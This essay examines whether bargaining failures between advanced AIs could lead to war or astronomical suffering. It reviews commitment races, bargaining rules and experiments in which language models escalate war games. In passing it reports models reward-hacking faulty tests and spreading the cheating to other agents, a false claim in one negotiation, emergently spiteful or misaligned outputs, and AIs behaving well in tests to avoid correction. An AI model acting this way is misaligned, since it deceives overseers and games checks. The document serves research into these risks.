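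Samin and DiGiovanni argued about this again in 2026, in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Samin expected that smart agents using logical decision theory would solve the problem straightforwardly. DiGiovanni replied that this only showed it would be foolish to threaten an agent known to follow Samin's policy. The threatener may have committed when it expected the target to follow some other policy, so the threat may have been a good gamble at the time even though it turned out to be a mistake.

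How good the gamble was again depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. With Samin's payoffs, a threatener that can't see the target's policy gains by committing if it thinks the chance of the target giving in is above (2 + c)/(5 + c), where c is the threatener's loss if the target refuses. If c is 100, it has to be more than 97% sure, but if c is 1, anything above 50% is enough. A threatener would therefore have to be very overconfident to risk a war in which both sides lose nearly everything, but not to make a threat it would lose little by carrying out. This supports the skeptics in cases like nuclear war, but much less in the case of the hardware-builder.

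In later comments, Kokotajlo also pointed out that bullying benefits an agent only if most others are pushovers. If many agents have defences against exploitation, a bully gets into many nasty fights and the others may gang up on it. He thought most AIs would probably have such defences, since evolution and culture have given people plenty of them and AIs may pick them up in training. DiGiovanni, too, suspects that only an agent with rather extreme values and little to lose would want to make these threats, though he adds that misaligned AIs might be like that.

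An older proposal by Yudkowsky tries to limit the damage when demands clash. Each side lists possible deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for the side listing it and slightly worse for the other side, and the two lists should meet at a deal that avoids a fight. Neither side gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness, because each side's concessions also leave the other slightly worse off.

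DiGiovanni objects that one side might refuse to take part in the procedure. In his example, a misaligned AI, Clippy, expects an aligned AI, Friendly, to back down without a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly may demand more, knowing that a breakdown in bargaining would do less harm, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but this promise is harder to make credible than most because Friendly would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

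### Acting on the policy one would have chosen earlier

Some people think capable agents can avoid rushed commitments by being updateless, meaning that they act on the policy they would have chosen before learning anything. The standard example is a coin toss. After heads, someone asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. After tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying gains it nothing.

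An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself in advance against threats, so there seems to be no hurry. It can wait until a threat arrives and then do whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit to. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that this only replaces one problem with another, because the agent still has to decide which information to let affect its choices. Learning more about the world helps it act better, but if it lets what it learns about its opponent affect its choice, the opponent can manipulate it.

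Suppose an agent plays Chicken by going straight if the other driver seems likely to swerve, and swerving otherwise. A driver who discovers this will look determined to go straight so that the agent swerves. The agent could instead ignore whatever it learns about the other driver and choose on its initial beliefs alone. But if both drivers do this and both start out thinking that the other will probably swerve, they crash. The agent could also learn everything first and then decide what to use, but that decision would depend on everything it had learned, so it would be open to manipulation again.

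DiGiovanni makes a similar distinction. Updatelessness may help an agent that would otherwise have committed foolishly because it didn't know of some fair way to divide things. It doesn't help when two agents both fully understand the situation and each prefers not to let the other's demand influence its own, because they are still playing a simultaneous game of Chicken.

Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will converge on the same kind of updatelessness and coordinate easily. Strongly updateless agents bet everything on their initial beliefs, and he suspects that more flexible agents may survive longer, much as cautious gamblers outlast those who stake everything on the bet with the best average return. But flexible agents might also lose most of their resources to bullies, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

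In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Soto also asked why fairness should be what everyone adjusts to. A threatener could inspect a target's notion of fairness and punish it for having the wrong one, which would give a target that believed $5 was fair a reason to believe $4 was fair instead. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents refuse to reward an opponent for outwitting them in this way, so the opponent gains nothing by trying. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could behave like this, and that perhaps most would, but asked why it was likely, since an agent that refuses also loses whatever it could have had.

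Supporters of logical decision theory had not derived these results from it either. A reader of Samin's 2024 post asked whether he could formalise the theory well enough to prove that games would turn out as he described. Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem about a year earlier. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, wrote that he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that there might be no good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, but didn't know how to derive it from first principles.

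The Ultimatum Game calculations are sound, but they cover only one policy. Proving that rational agents will adopt that policy would be a much bigger result, and would also require specifying what they should count as fair.

### Whether there is any hurry

Even without a complete theory, AIs could avoid many bad commitments if they had time to think. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about superintelligences that bargain by simulating one another, argues that they would have plenty of time, because they would face only two deadlines and neither would force them to decide hastily. An AI should decide before it reads the other side's commitment, and before its own reasoning has used so much computing power that the other side can't simulate it.

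One defence against a threat is refusing to look at it. In a game of chicken, a driver in a blindfold can't see that the other has thrown out his steering wheel, so if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. But as Kokotajlo pointed out, wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment. The driver commits to acting on a guess about the other driver, and both drivers' guesses may be wrong.

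The forum post therefore proposes a rule to keep wrong guesses from being disastrous. Each side commits to demanding a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each side destroys any part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand leaves over. It then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. The extra punishment is meant to make greedy demands risky.

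The rule works well for small overlaps, but the losses grow quickly as the overlap increases. If both sides demand d percent of the pie, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent. At 51%, this gives the 47% in the post. At 60%, the demand in the standoff over the solar system, each ends up with 20%, and three fifths of the pie is lost. If both demand two thirds, nothing is left. The post relies on superintelligences guessing each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps.

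In one version of the post, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might as well give in to an opponent that became immovable without knowing that this would work, since giving in then doesn't encourage anyone to become immovable. But if agents make that exception, opponents that rush into commitments without thinking will win after all.

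Samin thinks you should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it exactly like a negotiator who wrote the same thing, because otherwise negotiators will make themselves as immovable as stones. Critics raised the case of an ordinary boulder rolling towards your car, where everyone agrees you should swerve. Samin replies that you should swerve for boulders that nobody sent to influence you. This is consistent, but it gives threateners a reason to disguise their threats as accidents, and the target has to be able to tell the difference. A reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggests that the disguise would become less effective, because everyone will start to suspect stones if most of them turn out to be former bargainers.

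The fair-demand policy also requires the target to see how much the other side is really claiming. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models a player who claims resources and a second player who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. His model always has some chance of conflict, even though both players know each other's preferences exactly, and the risk grows as the observation gets noisier. If the second player accepted every claim that looked modest, the first would have a reason to claim more and hope it went unnoticed.

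In Wolitzky's model, repetition makes it possible to deter aggressive claims if both players can see the signal that the second player receives. If only the second player sees it, deterrence may be impossible. This difficulty doesn't arise when two players split $10, because both can see how much $4 is. Two AIs dividing a solar system might disagree about what each part is worth, and so about whether a demand is unfair.

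### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

A target could also use a rule for dividing gains that doesn't reward threats. Diffractor, a pseudonymous forum writer, explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* why this is harder than it sounds. One standard rule, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, splits the players' maximum combined gains evenly, then adjusts the split according to how they would do in a contest in which each tries to beat the other by as much as possible. If one player invents a button that costs nothing to press and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule awards the inventor an extra $500. The inventor gets this without having to press the button, so players have a reason to invent more harmful ones.

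In a follow-up, Diffractor proposed a replacement, the ROSE value. In the simplest case, Bob can choose among several actions and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him, but another action would be better for the two of them combined. Alice offers him just enough money that he ends up with $41.01 if he takes the other action. Bob gets what he could have had by pursuing his own interests, and nothing for his ability to hurt her. If he brings a gun to the negotiation, she pays the same amount. Diffractor proved that, in this simple case, no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the result stays the same when a player is given extra actions that only destroy the other player's gains.

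When both players can act, the rule averages two versions of the game, one where Alice moves first and one where Bob does. A threat that destroys the same amount whatever the target does still has no effect. But a player can gain by making the target's other options worse while leaving the concession it wants untouched, which is how most threats work. This gain is limited by the concession's value to the threatener and doesn't grow with the harm to the target, so a torture threat gains no more than a milder threat that extracts the same concession. If AIs used the rule, they would have much less reason to look for the most horrible thing they could threaten, which is what proponents fear most.

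Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoided this weakness but still needed a good deal of work. Even a perfect rule wouldn't solve DiGiovanni's problem, because a threatener that has committed to a larger share isn't using the rule, and the target still has to decide how often to refuse it. The ROSE value also selects several deals in some bargaining problems, so two AIs that both accept it could still disagree about which to make.

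### Whom the policy protects

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that agents with logical decision theory cooperate with one another when it gets them more of what they want, not out of kindness. An AI that wants paperclips will defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate anyway. It will deal fairly with people only if their behaviour depends on whether it does. To arrange that, they would have to understand its mind well enough to tell a real promise from a fake one. Soares thinks anyone who understood AI minds that well could probably build a friendly AI instead.

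His point is about trade, but it also applies to threats. A perfectly rational threatener leaves alone only those who would refuse often enough, so an AI that had learned to give in would be a good target even if every superintelligence used logical decision theory. Dai doubted that AIs which learn bargaining from people would do better than people, who often give in to threats, even empty ones. He also thought exploitation could be much worse than it is now, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and hand everything over.

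Kokotajlo was more hopeful. He noted that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to end up with something similar after some squabbling, but still called the risk unacceptably high. If a really nasty conflict happened, he thought much of the blame would probably lie with AIs that defer to people about bargaining, or with people who had built AIs that were naive bullies and cowards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also warns that early AGIs might bargain badly, since bargaining skill doesn't automatically come with other abilities.

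### What each side still has to show

Skeptics have a good answer to the claim that rational agents must give in to whoever commits first. For that answer to support a prediction of peace, they need a reason to expect threateners to learn how a target will respond before committing, even early on, when AIs have little bargaining experience and may not be able to predict one another. They also need to say what a target should do when a threatener would lose almost nothing by carrying out its threat. Refusing half the time would be a terrible policy unless it prevented nearly all such threats.

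Proponents need to show that someone would make those threats. Against a target that follows the fair-demand policy, an unfair demand earns less than a fair one, so the threatener must be badly informed, unusually willing to gamble, or indifferent to losses that would deter others. DiGiovanni has shown that such a threatener can be rational, but not that one is likely to be among the few AIs powerful enough to matter, and he himself guesses that most agents will prefer fair demands. A rough estimate of how often AIs would commit blindly would be more useful here than another proof about what ideal agents could do.

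## What evidence exists on how advanced AI would bargain

Nobody has seen two superintelligent agents bargain, so proponents have to predict their behavior from models of ideal reasoners, the history of people and states, and experiments on much weaker language models. A skeptic can respect this work and still doubt that it tells us how a superintelligence would respond to a threat from another. Alignment research also concerns systems that don't exist yet, but alignment researchers can at least watch today's models cheat on tests despite instructions not to. Moving money and talent from alignment to conflict would then mean leaving a problem we can partly observe for one that is still mostly hypothetical.

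### What theory and analogy can establish

Fearon's formal model shows how private information can lead rational agents into a war, and DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents with the right commitment devices could avoid one. Neither result gives the probability of war between real AIs, because that depends on how often its assumptions hold.

More rigorous proofs don't remove this limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers eight small programs that can read each other's source code before playing a game. It gives computer-checked proofs of the outcome of every possible pairing, some written by hand and some by an AI built on Anthropic's Claude models. We can be sure how these eight programs would play against one another. But which program an agent would choose depends on which others are available, and nobody knows which programs an advanced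 AI would have to choose from.

In his 2020 agenda, Clifton raised the more basic worry that powerful AI systems may not behave like rational agents, because training might leave them with a messy collection of rules of thumb that no simple set of goals can summarise. Theorems about rational agents, whether they imply peace or war, would be a poor guide to such systems.

Some evidence comes by analogy from how people and states have bargained. States go to war and people carry out threats, so human intelligence doesn't guarantee a settlement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AIs to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight one another. This illustrates well why greater ability needn't bring peace, but it doesn't show how often AIs would fight. Someone who thinks of the July 1914 crisis will expect more conflict than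 someone who thinks of how rarely people are kidnapped, and neither comparison involves agents that can copy themselves or inspect each other's code.

Evolution may be more useful as a source of hypotheses. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a 2024 plan for experiments at CLR, Taylor suggests looking at how evolutionary psychologists explain human spite and vengefulness, and then asking whether training could produce something similar in AIs, a question researchers can test.

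### What researchers had observed by early 2025

Hammond and colleagues tried to tie the risks they described to actual cases. Of the thirteen case studies in their report, three are historical, seven come from published research and three are their own experiments. Five concern conflict: automated deterrence, simulated military crises, shared resources, market manipulation and the failure of cooperation to develop among language models.

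The shared-resource case comes from a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of agents had to fish a lake, graze a pasture or manage pollution without ruining the resource they all depended on. The researchers tested 15 language models, and even the best sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. This is mutually harmful conflict in a broad sense, because restraint would have left all the agents better off, but it is very different from extortion. Hammond and colleagues also expect AIs to bring new and more sophisticated kinds of coercion, but none of their thirteen cases is of one AI extorting another, so blackmail between AIs was still a conjecture in early 2025.

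One of their own experiments suggests that agents with incompatible conventions can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing, unlike the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's story, which have incompatible rules of fairness. They trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, so that the first pulled over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the second to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

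### Experiments on escalation and cooperation

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in war games, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. These were mostly short exercises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over many turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose an action from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

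At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the simulation's random accidents escalated it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions Payne examined.

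The rules of the game explain a good part of these results, so they support the proponents less strongly than they appear to. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, so one side's gain was the other's loss. No division of territory was one that both sides would prefer to fighting, so the game lacked the bargaining range that makes war wasteful in Fearon's model. A model could still have treated avoiding nuclear war as a goal in itself, but a model playing only to win had little reason to concede anything.

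The prompts may have mattered too. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable and intuitive "with bravado", and Gemini later used nearly the same words to explain its tactics. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. The same prompts led to very different games. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7.

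GPT-5.2's behavior also changed sharply with the scenario. In games against other models, it won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one, because it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. He also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all were in English. His simulation is better evidence that a model's restraint can disappear when the situation changes than it is evidence that two AIs would reject a settlement they both preferred.

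Evidence from games with room for mutual gain is more mixed. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven companies played 38 games, in almost 52,000 trials. The models were about as good as one another at coordinating and thinking strategically, but they differed widely in how often they cooperated in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time and Google's 8 to 57%. Some models cooperated to the end, some defected only in the last round, and some defected from the start. This fits DiGiovanni's suspicion that capable agents can become similarly skilled without coming to bargain in the same way.

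Models that bargain in words don't always behave like Payne's leaders. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites one finding that language models are keener than people to reach agreement, which makes their deals more efficient but may make them less equal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 with full, coarse or very little information. With very little, one negotiation included a false claim about costs, the sort of misrepresentation that Fearon thought could lead to war. Safeguards blocked eight trades with very little information, five with coarse information and none with full information. But when copies of the same model negotiated, final-offer ultimatums were more common with full information, appearing in 17 of 30 negotiations, than with coarse information, where they appeared in 5 of 30.

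### Games in which models read each other's code

The optimistic theorems about AI cooperation assume that agents can understand each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. A model that misjudges about one program in eight isn't reliable enough to verify a treaty between rivals, especially if they are trying to fool it. But these were 2025 models, and accuracy is likely to improve.

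Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each round, each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten rounds. The researchers then used the scores to simulate evolution, in which the types of agent that scored well became more common.

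In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. Even with perfect access to each other's code, which real rivals might not have, the agents didn't reliably end up cooperating. However, the deceivers and score-maximisers exploited the cooperators only moderately.

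### Cheating that spreads between agents

One of the largest recent experiments with groups of agents studied cheating rather than bargaining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents were given programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats on display, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of the rest. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

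The cheating was social contagion rather than failed bargaining, because the agents had nothing to divide, made no demands and didn't lose when a teammate succeeded. Vaid's results matter here mainly as a warning about method, since testing these agents only one at a time would have missed most of the cheating. A test for spite or aggression could miss just as much if it left out the other agents.

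### From language models to superintelligence

More capable systems may avoid many of the mistakes today's models make. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes AI negotiators that quickly work out what the other side cares about and act on it, but don't reliably get what they want in return. Requiring them to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't help. A superintelligence would presumably do better, so these failures are weak evidence of how it would bargain.

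But cooperation doesn't seem to improve automatically with ability. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in a public goods game, in which everyone shares the benefits of what each player contributes, and found that models trained to reason cooperated less. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another at no cost, yet OpenAI's o3 treated information as leverage and called one item "a great bargaining chip", though the setting had no market. A weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, almost never withheld things on purpose but still did badly because it lacked competence. Poor results can therefore come from hard bargaining or from incompetence, and only incompetence is sure to shrink as models improve. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues expect agents with the same goals to coordinate better as they become more capable, but warn that conflict between agents with different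 goals may get worse.

Simulations also lack real stakes. A simulated nuclear strike kills nobody, and the model that orders it loses nothing it cares about. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but he also notes that the human record is short. No great power has used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another in 80 years, and some of that may be luck. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies the stakes by adding sentences to its scenarios, such as one that presents a threat as existential. This can show how a model responds to a description of high stakes, but not how it would respond to real ones. Taylor admits that CLR can't simulate a high-stakes conflict faithfully enough to check whether its measurements would predict one, and may never be able to.

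It is also hard to tell whether a model wants anything in these games or is just playing a part. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models received unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, and most rejected more offers, as people do in the same circumstances. But researchers have studied the Ultimatum Game so often that the models may have learned this pattern from their training data. If so, a model that turns down $2 out of $10 is imitating the subjects of old experiments, unlike the hardware-builder in the standoff over the solar system, which really wants hardware.

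Experiments that assign roles to AIs may predict fairly well how an agent would negotiate for a company, since that agent is also playing an assigned role, with real money at stake. They are a much weaker guide to how a misaligned AI with goals nobody chose would bargain. Such an AI might also behave well during tests to avoid correction, which Taylor says measurement methods would have to account for.

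### What proponents can reply

Skeptics who say that we can't predict how superintelligences would bargain shouldn't be sure that they would settle. The fact that nobody has seen a war between superintelligences doesn't justify setting its probability near zero. But ranking work on conflict above other work requires more than the possibility of war. The ranking may depend on whether the chance of war is closer to 10% or to one in ten thousand, and our ignorance gives us no reason to prefer the higher estimate.

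A better reply is that future systems will probably be developed from today's models and training methods. If so, researchers can study now how training produces dangerous traits, even if they can't observe the final systems. Taylor's agenda is based on this idea and proposes measuring traits that would make an AI more likely to start or escalate a conflict, such as spite, vengefulness, a liking for risk and a tendency to make large threats. Researchers would check whether different tests for the same trait give consistent results, whether small changes in wording alter the results, and whether the results hold for models of different sizes. Maxime Riché was already training models to be spiteful in simple games and testing whether they became spiteful in other settings. He and several colleagues were also experimenting with surrogate goals in language models.

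Some evidence suggests that traits do spread in this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes work by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, though they hadn't been trained to do so, and some produced misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. This makes it more plausible that a developer could create a spiteful bargainer by accident, though it doesn't show that AIs will become spiteful bargainers.

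The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved from measuring these traits towards understanding and steering how they arise. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict, though it says that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely. Work on bargaining continues separately. DiGiovanni plans to look for clear mistakes by current models, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, first in chats and eventually in settings like Payne's simulation. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how he would run these tests and what he would count as a clear mistake.

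He expects such mistakes in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and doesn't know how well the results will apply to future AIs. A search for failures can also find striking examples without showing how common they are. Such examples could persuade a developer to fix a particular flaw, but they wouldn't provide the missing estimate of how often AIs would fight.

### A priority or a research budget

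Proponents can also argue that limited evidence is a reason to gather more. This is reasonable, but how much funding it justifies depends on whether the research could change anyone's mind.

Suppose a funder has $100 million for AI safety. The funder thinks there is a 10% chance that a dollar spent on conflict does three times as much good as a dollar spent on alignment, and a 90% chance that it does a tenth as much. On average, a dollar spent on conflict does 0.39 times as much good, so for now the money should go to alignment. A study that settled the question would be worth paying for if it cost less than about $17 million, because there is a 10% chance it would lead the funder to move the remaining money to conflict, where it would do three times as much good.

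No study of today's models would settle how advanced AI would bargain. The funder should switch only if the chance that conflict work is better rises from 10% to above 31%. To raise the chance that far, a result must be about four times as likely if conflict work is better as if alignment is better. If language models differ so much from superintelligence that the result is only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to about 14% and the funder should not switch. The study would then be useful only for helping researchers design a better one. Taylor is more optimistic that her agenda will build skills than that it will answer particular questions, and thinks CLR will probably change direction substantially within a few years.

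Researchers could learn more about destructive conflict from Payne's simulation if both sides could gain from a settlement and if the amount a side lost by carrying out a threat varied from game to game. They could also repeat the same test on each new generation of models to see whether one generation's results predict how the next behaves. Hammond and colleagues also call for studies of how well simulations match the behavior of deployed AIs. This work would show whether results hold under even slightly different conditions, though it would not reproduce a standoff between superintelligences.

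This work is cheap compared with most AI research. The $400,000 sought in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* is 0.4% of the imaginary funder's money. A skeptic could support several times as much research on AI bargaining as exists today without agreeing that conflict should come before alignment. To justify that priority, proponents would need evidence that the danger is large, and showing that more evidence is needed isn't enough.

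## Whether conflict between AIs would lead to astronomical suffering

Two AIs whose only goal is to acquire computing hardware could blow up each other's data centres for years without causing astronomical suffering. They might kill everyone on Earth, but the case for prioritizing conflict depends on a good share of fights ending in something worse than extinction. Taylor says the Center on Long-Term Risk most fears fights in which an AI creates suffering deliberately. A skeptic who expects AIs to fight often can still doubt that many of their fights would be like that.

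### If one AI has no rivals

AIs may never come into conflict if one pulls far enough ahead to shut down every competing project. telofy guessed that this was unlikely. Even if it is likely, this objection reduces the risk from conflict without eliminating it. A 50% chance that a single AI takes over would halve the risk, and a skeptic would have to be 90% sure of a takeover to cut it by a factor of ten.

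The AI would also have to be dominant enough to keep every weaker actor away from hardware that could run large numbers of suffering minds. Otherwise, a weaker actor could hold such minds hostage, just as terrorists take hostages even though governments are far more powerful. If the AI ruled on behalf of many groups of people, it would also have to stop them from threatening one another. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different values might share the far future, suggests that this could be difficult. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every threat that would destroy something of value, and it isn't obvious that everyone would accept a system that covered them all, or that it would last.

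Rivals could also appear later. Clifton considers AI civilisations that meet in the far future, and an AI that took over Earth peacefully might one day meet one that had taken over somewhere else. This possibility keeps the risk above zero, but it is a weak reason to work on conflict today. Both AIs would presumably be mature superintelligences with a long time to prepare, and the skeptics' case for a settlement is strongest for such AIs. Research done now would affect the meeting only if Earth's AI kept the same values or bargaining habits for a very long time.

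### Whether the war would have to last

Another objection is that wars end. It would be strange for two AIs to fight forever, and if they saw a real chance of this, neither should start a war.

This is a good argument against endless war between agents who can change their minds. However, a threatener who expects the other side to give in doesn't expect a war, and it may find out too late that it was wrong. A short war could also cause astronomical suffering. If a threatener ran a trillion simulated minds at 1,000 times human speed, they would live through 10^15 years of experience in one year. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived averaged 50 years each, that is 200 times as much experience as all of them had together. The example assumes that simulated minds can suffer and that the threatener has the hardware.

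Conflict between AIs could cause astronomical suffering without using most of the available resources. Forethought considers a case where AIs or people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats they can. If bad things weigh as much as good ones, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the harm outweighs everything good in the other 99%. The 1% is an illustrative assumption. The weight of 100 could reflect a moral view that suffering matters more than happiness, or a discovery that extreme suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

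A punishment could also continue after the fighting had stopped. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) describes how training might produce an AI that never relents. Suppose AIs learn to cooperate in a training environment because each would punish any betrayal forever. If the threat deters every betrayal, no AI ever carries out the punishment. Training then puts no pressure on the AIs to make it milder, even if it would be wildly excessive in the real world.

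### AIs that care about nothing sentient

A threat has to endanger something its target values. An AI that wants only paperclips would not give up a factory to stop someone from torturing people, so a rival has no reason to threaten torture. Proponents accept that this rules out a large class of conflicts. Macé and colleagues say that conflict between AIs can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one of them is sufficiently intent-aligned, since otherwise the AIs would ignore human preferences whether they fought or not.

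Some suffering could still occur as a by-product. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering points out that a paperclip-maximising AI would have no qualms about simulating people or animals in unbearable pain if the computation was useful. A war might give it more uses for such simulations, for instance to predict how an enemy allied with humans would react. But it would have uses for them in peacetime too, and only the extra suffering that the war causes counts in favour of work on conflict.

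Some skeptics go further and say that it wouldn't matter even if one AI set out to ruin everything another AI valued. They argue that if an AI's values are unrelated to ours, the opposite of those values is unrelated to ours too. For example, if a universe full of paperclips is morally neutral, then so is a universe that a vindictive enemy has stripped of paperclips.

That seems right for paperclips, but it fails for values that concern minds. Suppose training leaves an AI wanting as many people as possible to express approval of it. If it succeeds, it might create a vast number of simulated people clapping, which could be close to neutral in value. An enemy that wanted the opposite might create a vast number of people in despair, which would be horrifying.

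Whether conflict between AIs would lead to astronomical suffering therefore depends a good deal on how many powerful AIs will have goals that involve minds. Every developer, even one with no interest in long-term risks, wants an AI that does roughly what people want, and even crude methods might bring an AI's goals close to human ones. Others expect training to produce goals that nobody would have guessed and that have no connection to anyone's welfare. If they are right, most wars between AIs would be over goals that don't involve minds, such as making paperclips.

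### Agents for whom fighting is worthwhile

In the standoff over the solar system, neither AI wanted the threat carried out, but some agents might. Clifton describes two extreme cases, both of which he calls "prima facie quite unlikely". A purely spiteful agent acts as though its goal were to give another agent as little as possible of what that other agent wants. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. These cases matter mainly as the far end of a spectrum of preferences that make conflict more likely by shrinking the range of settlements an agent prefers to fighting.

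The bargaining model shows how a milder case works. In the original example, a war would leave A with 0.5 on average and B with 0.3, so both preferred any split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. Now suppose A dislikes each unit B gets as much as it likes each unit of its own. A war is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to A, and a settlement is worth at least that much only if A gets 0.6 or more, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If B feels the same way about A, it will refuse any split that gives A more than 0.6. The bargaining range has shrunk to a single point, so the slightest disagreement about who would win could start a war.

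An AI would be in this position if training rewarded it for the gap between its own score and its rival's. Macé and colleagues think this kind of training could select for spite. Suppose two agents would each score 10 on a task, but one can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 5. It would then win 9 to 5, and a developer who keeps the agent with the higher score would keep the one that did the harm. If the developer judged each agent only by its own score, giving up the point would count against the agent that did it.

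They suggest three other routes to spite. Training might reward spite because opponents give in to an agent that seems willing to bear heavy losses. An AI that learns by imitating people might copy their habit of retaliating when they gain nothing from it. Or a small spiteful tendency picked up in training might become much stronger in new situations. Human behavior offers some guidance on which kinds of spite to expect. Few people have a general wish to inflict serious harm on others, but people everywhere want to punish perceived wrongdoers, and they often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. A vengeful AI is therefore easier to imagine than a purely spiteful one.

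This also complicates the fair-demand policy, the skeptics' favourite bargaining policy. An AI that follows it must sometimes refuse an offer even when refusing leaves it much worse off, and Taylor wants to test whether teaching a model to resist exploitation makes it more inclined to punish. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone could reduce spite in an AI whose alignment had failed. They would also think work on reducing spite less important if developers proved unlikely to train AIs in ways that encourage it.

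Spite doesn't necessarily cause suffering, though. A spiteful agent wants to frustrate what others want, so if its only opponent wants paperclips, it will destroy paperclips. It becomes much more dangerous when it also wants to hurt people, but a spiteful AI that ruled alone could do the same harm. Spite is therefore only partly a problem of conflict between AIs.

### Suffering without any war

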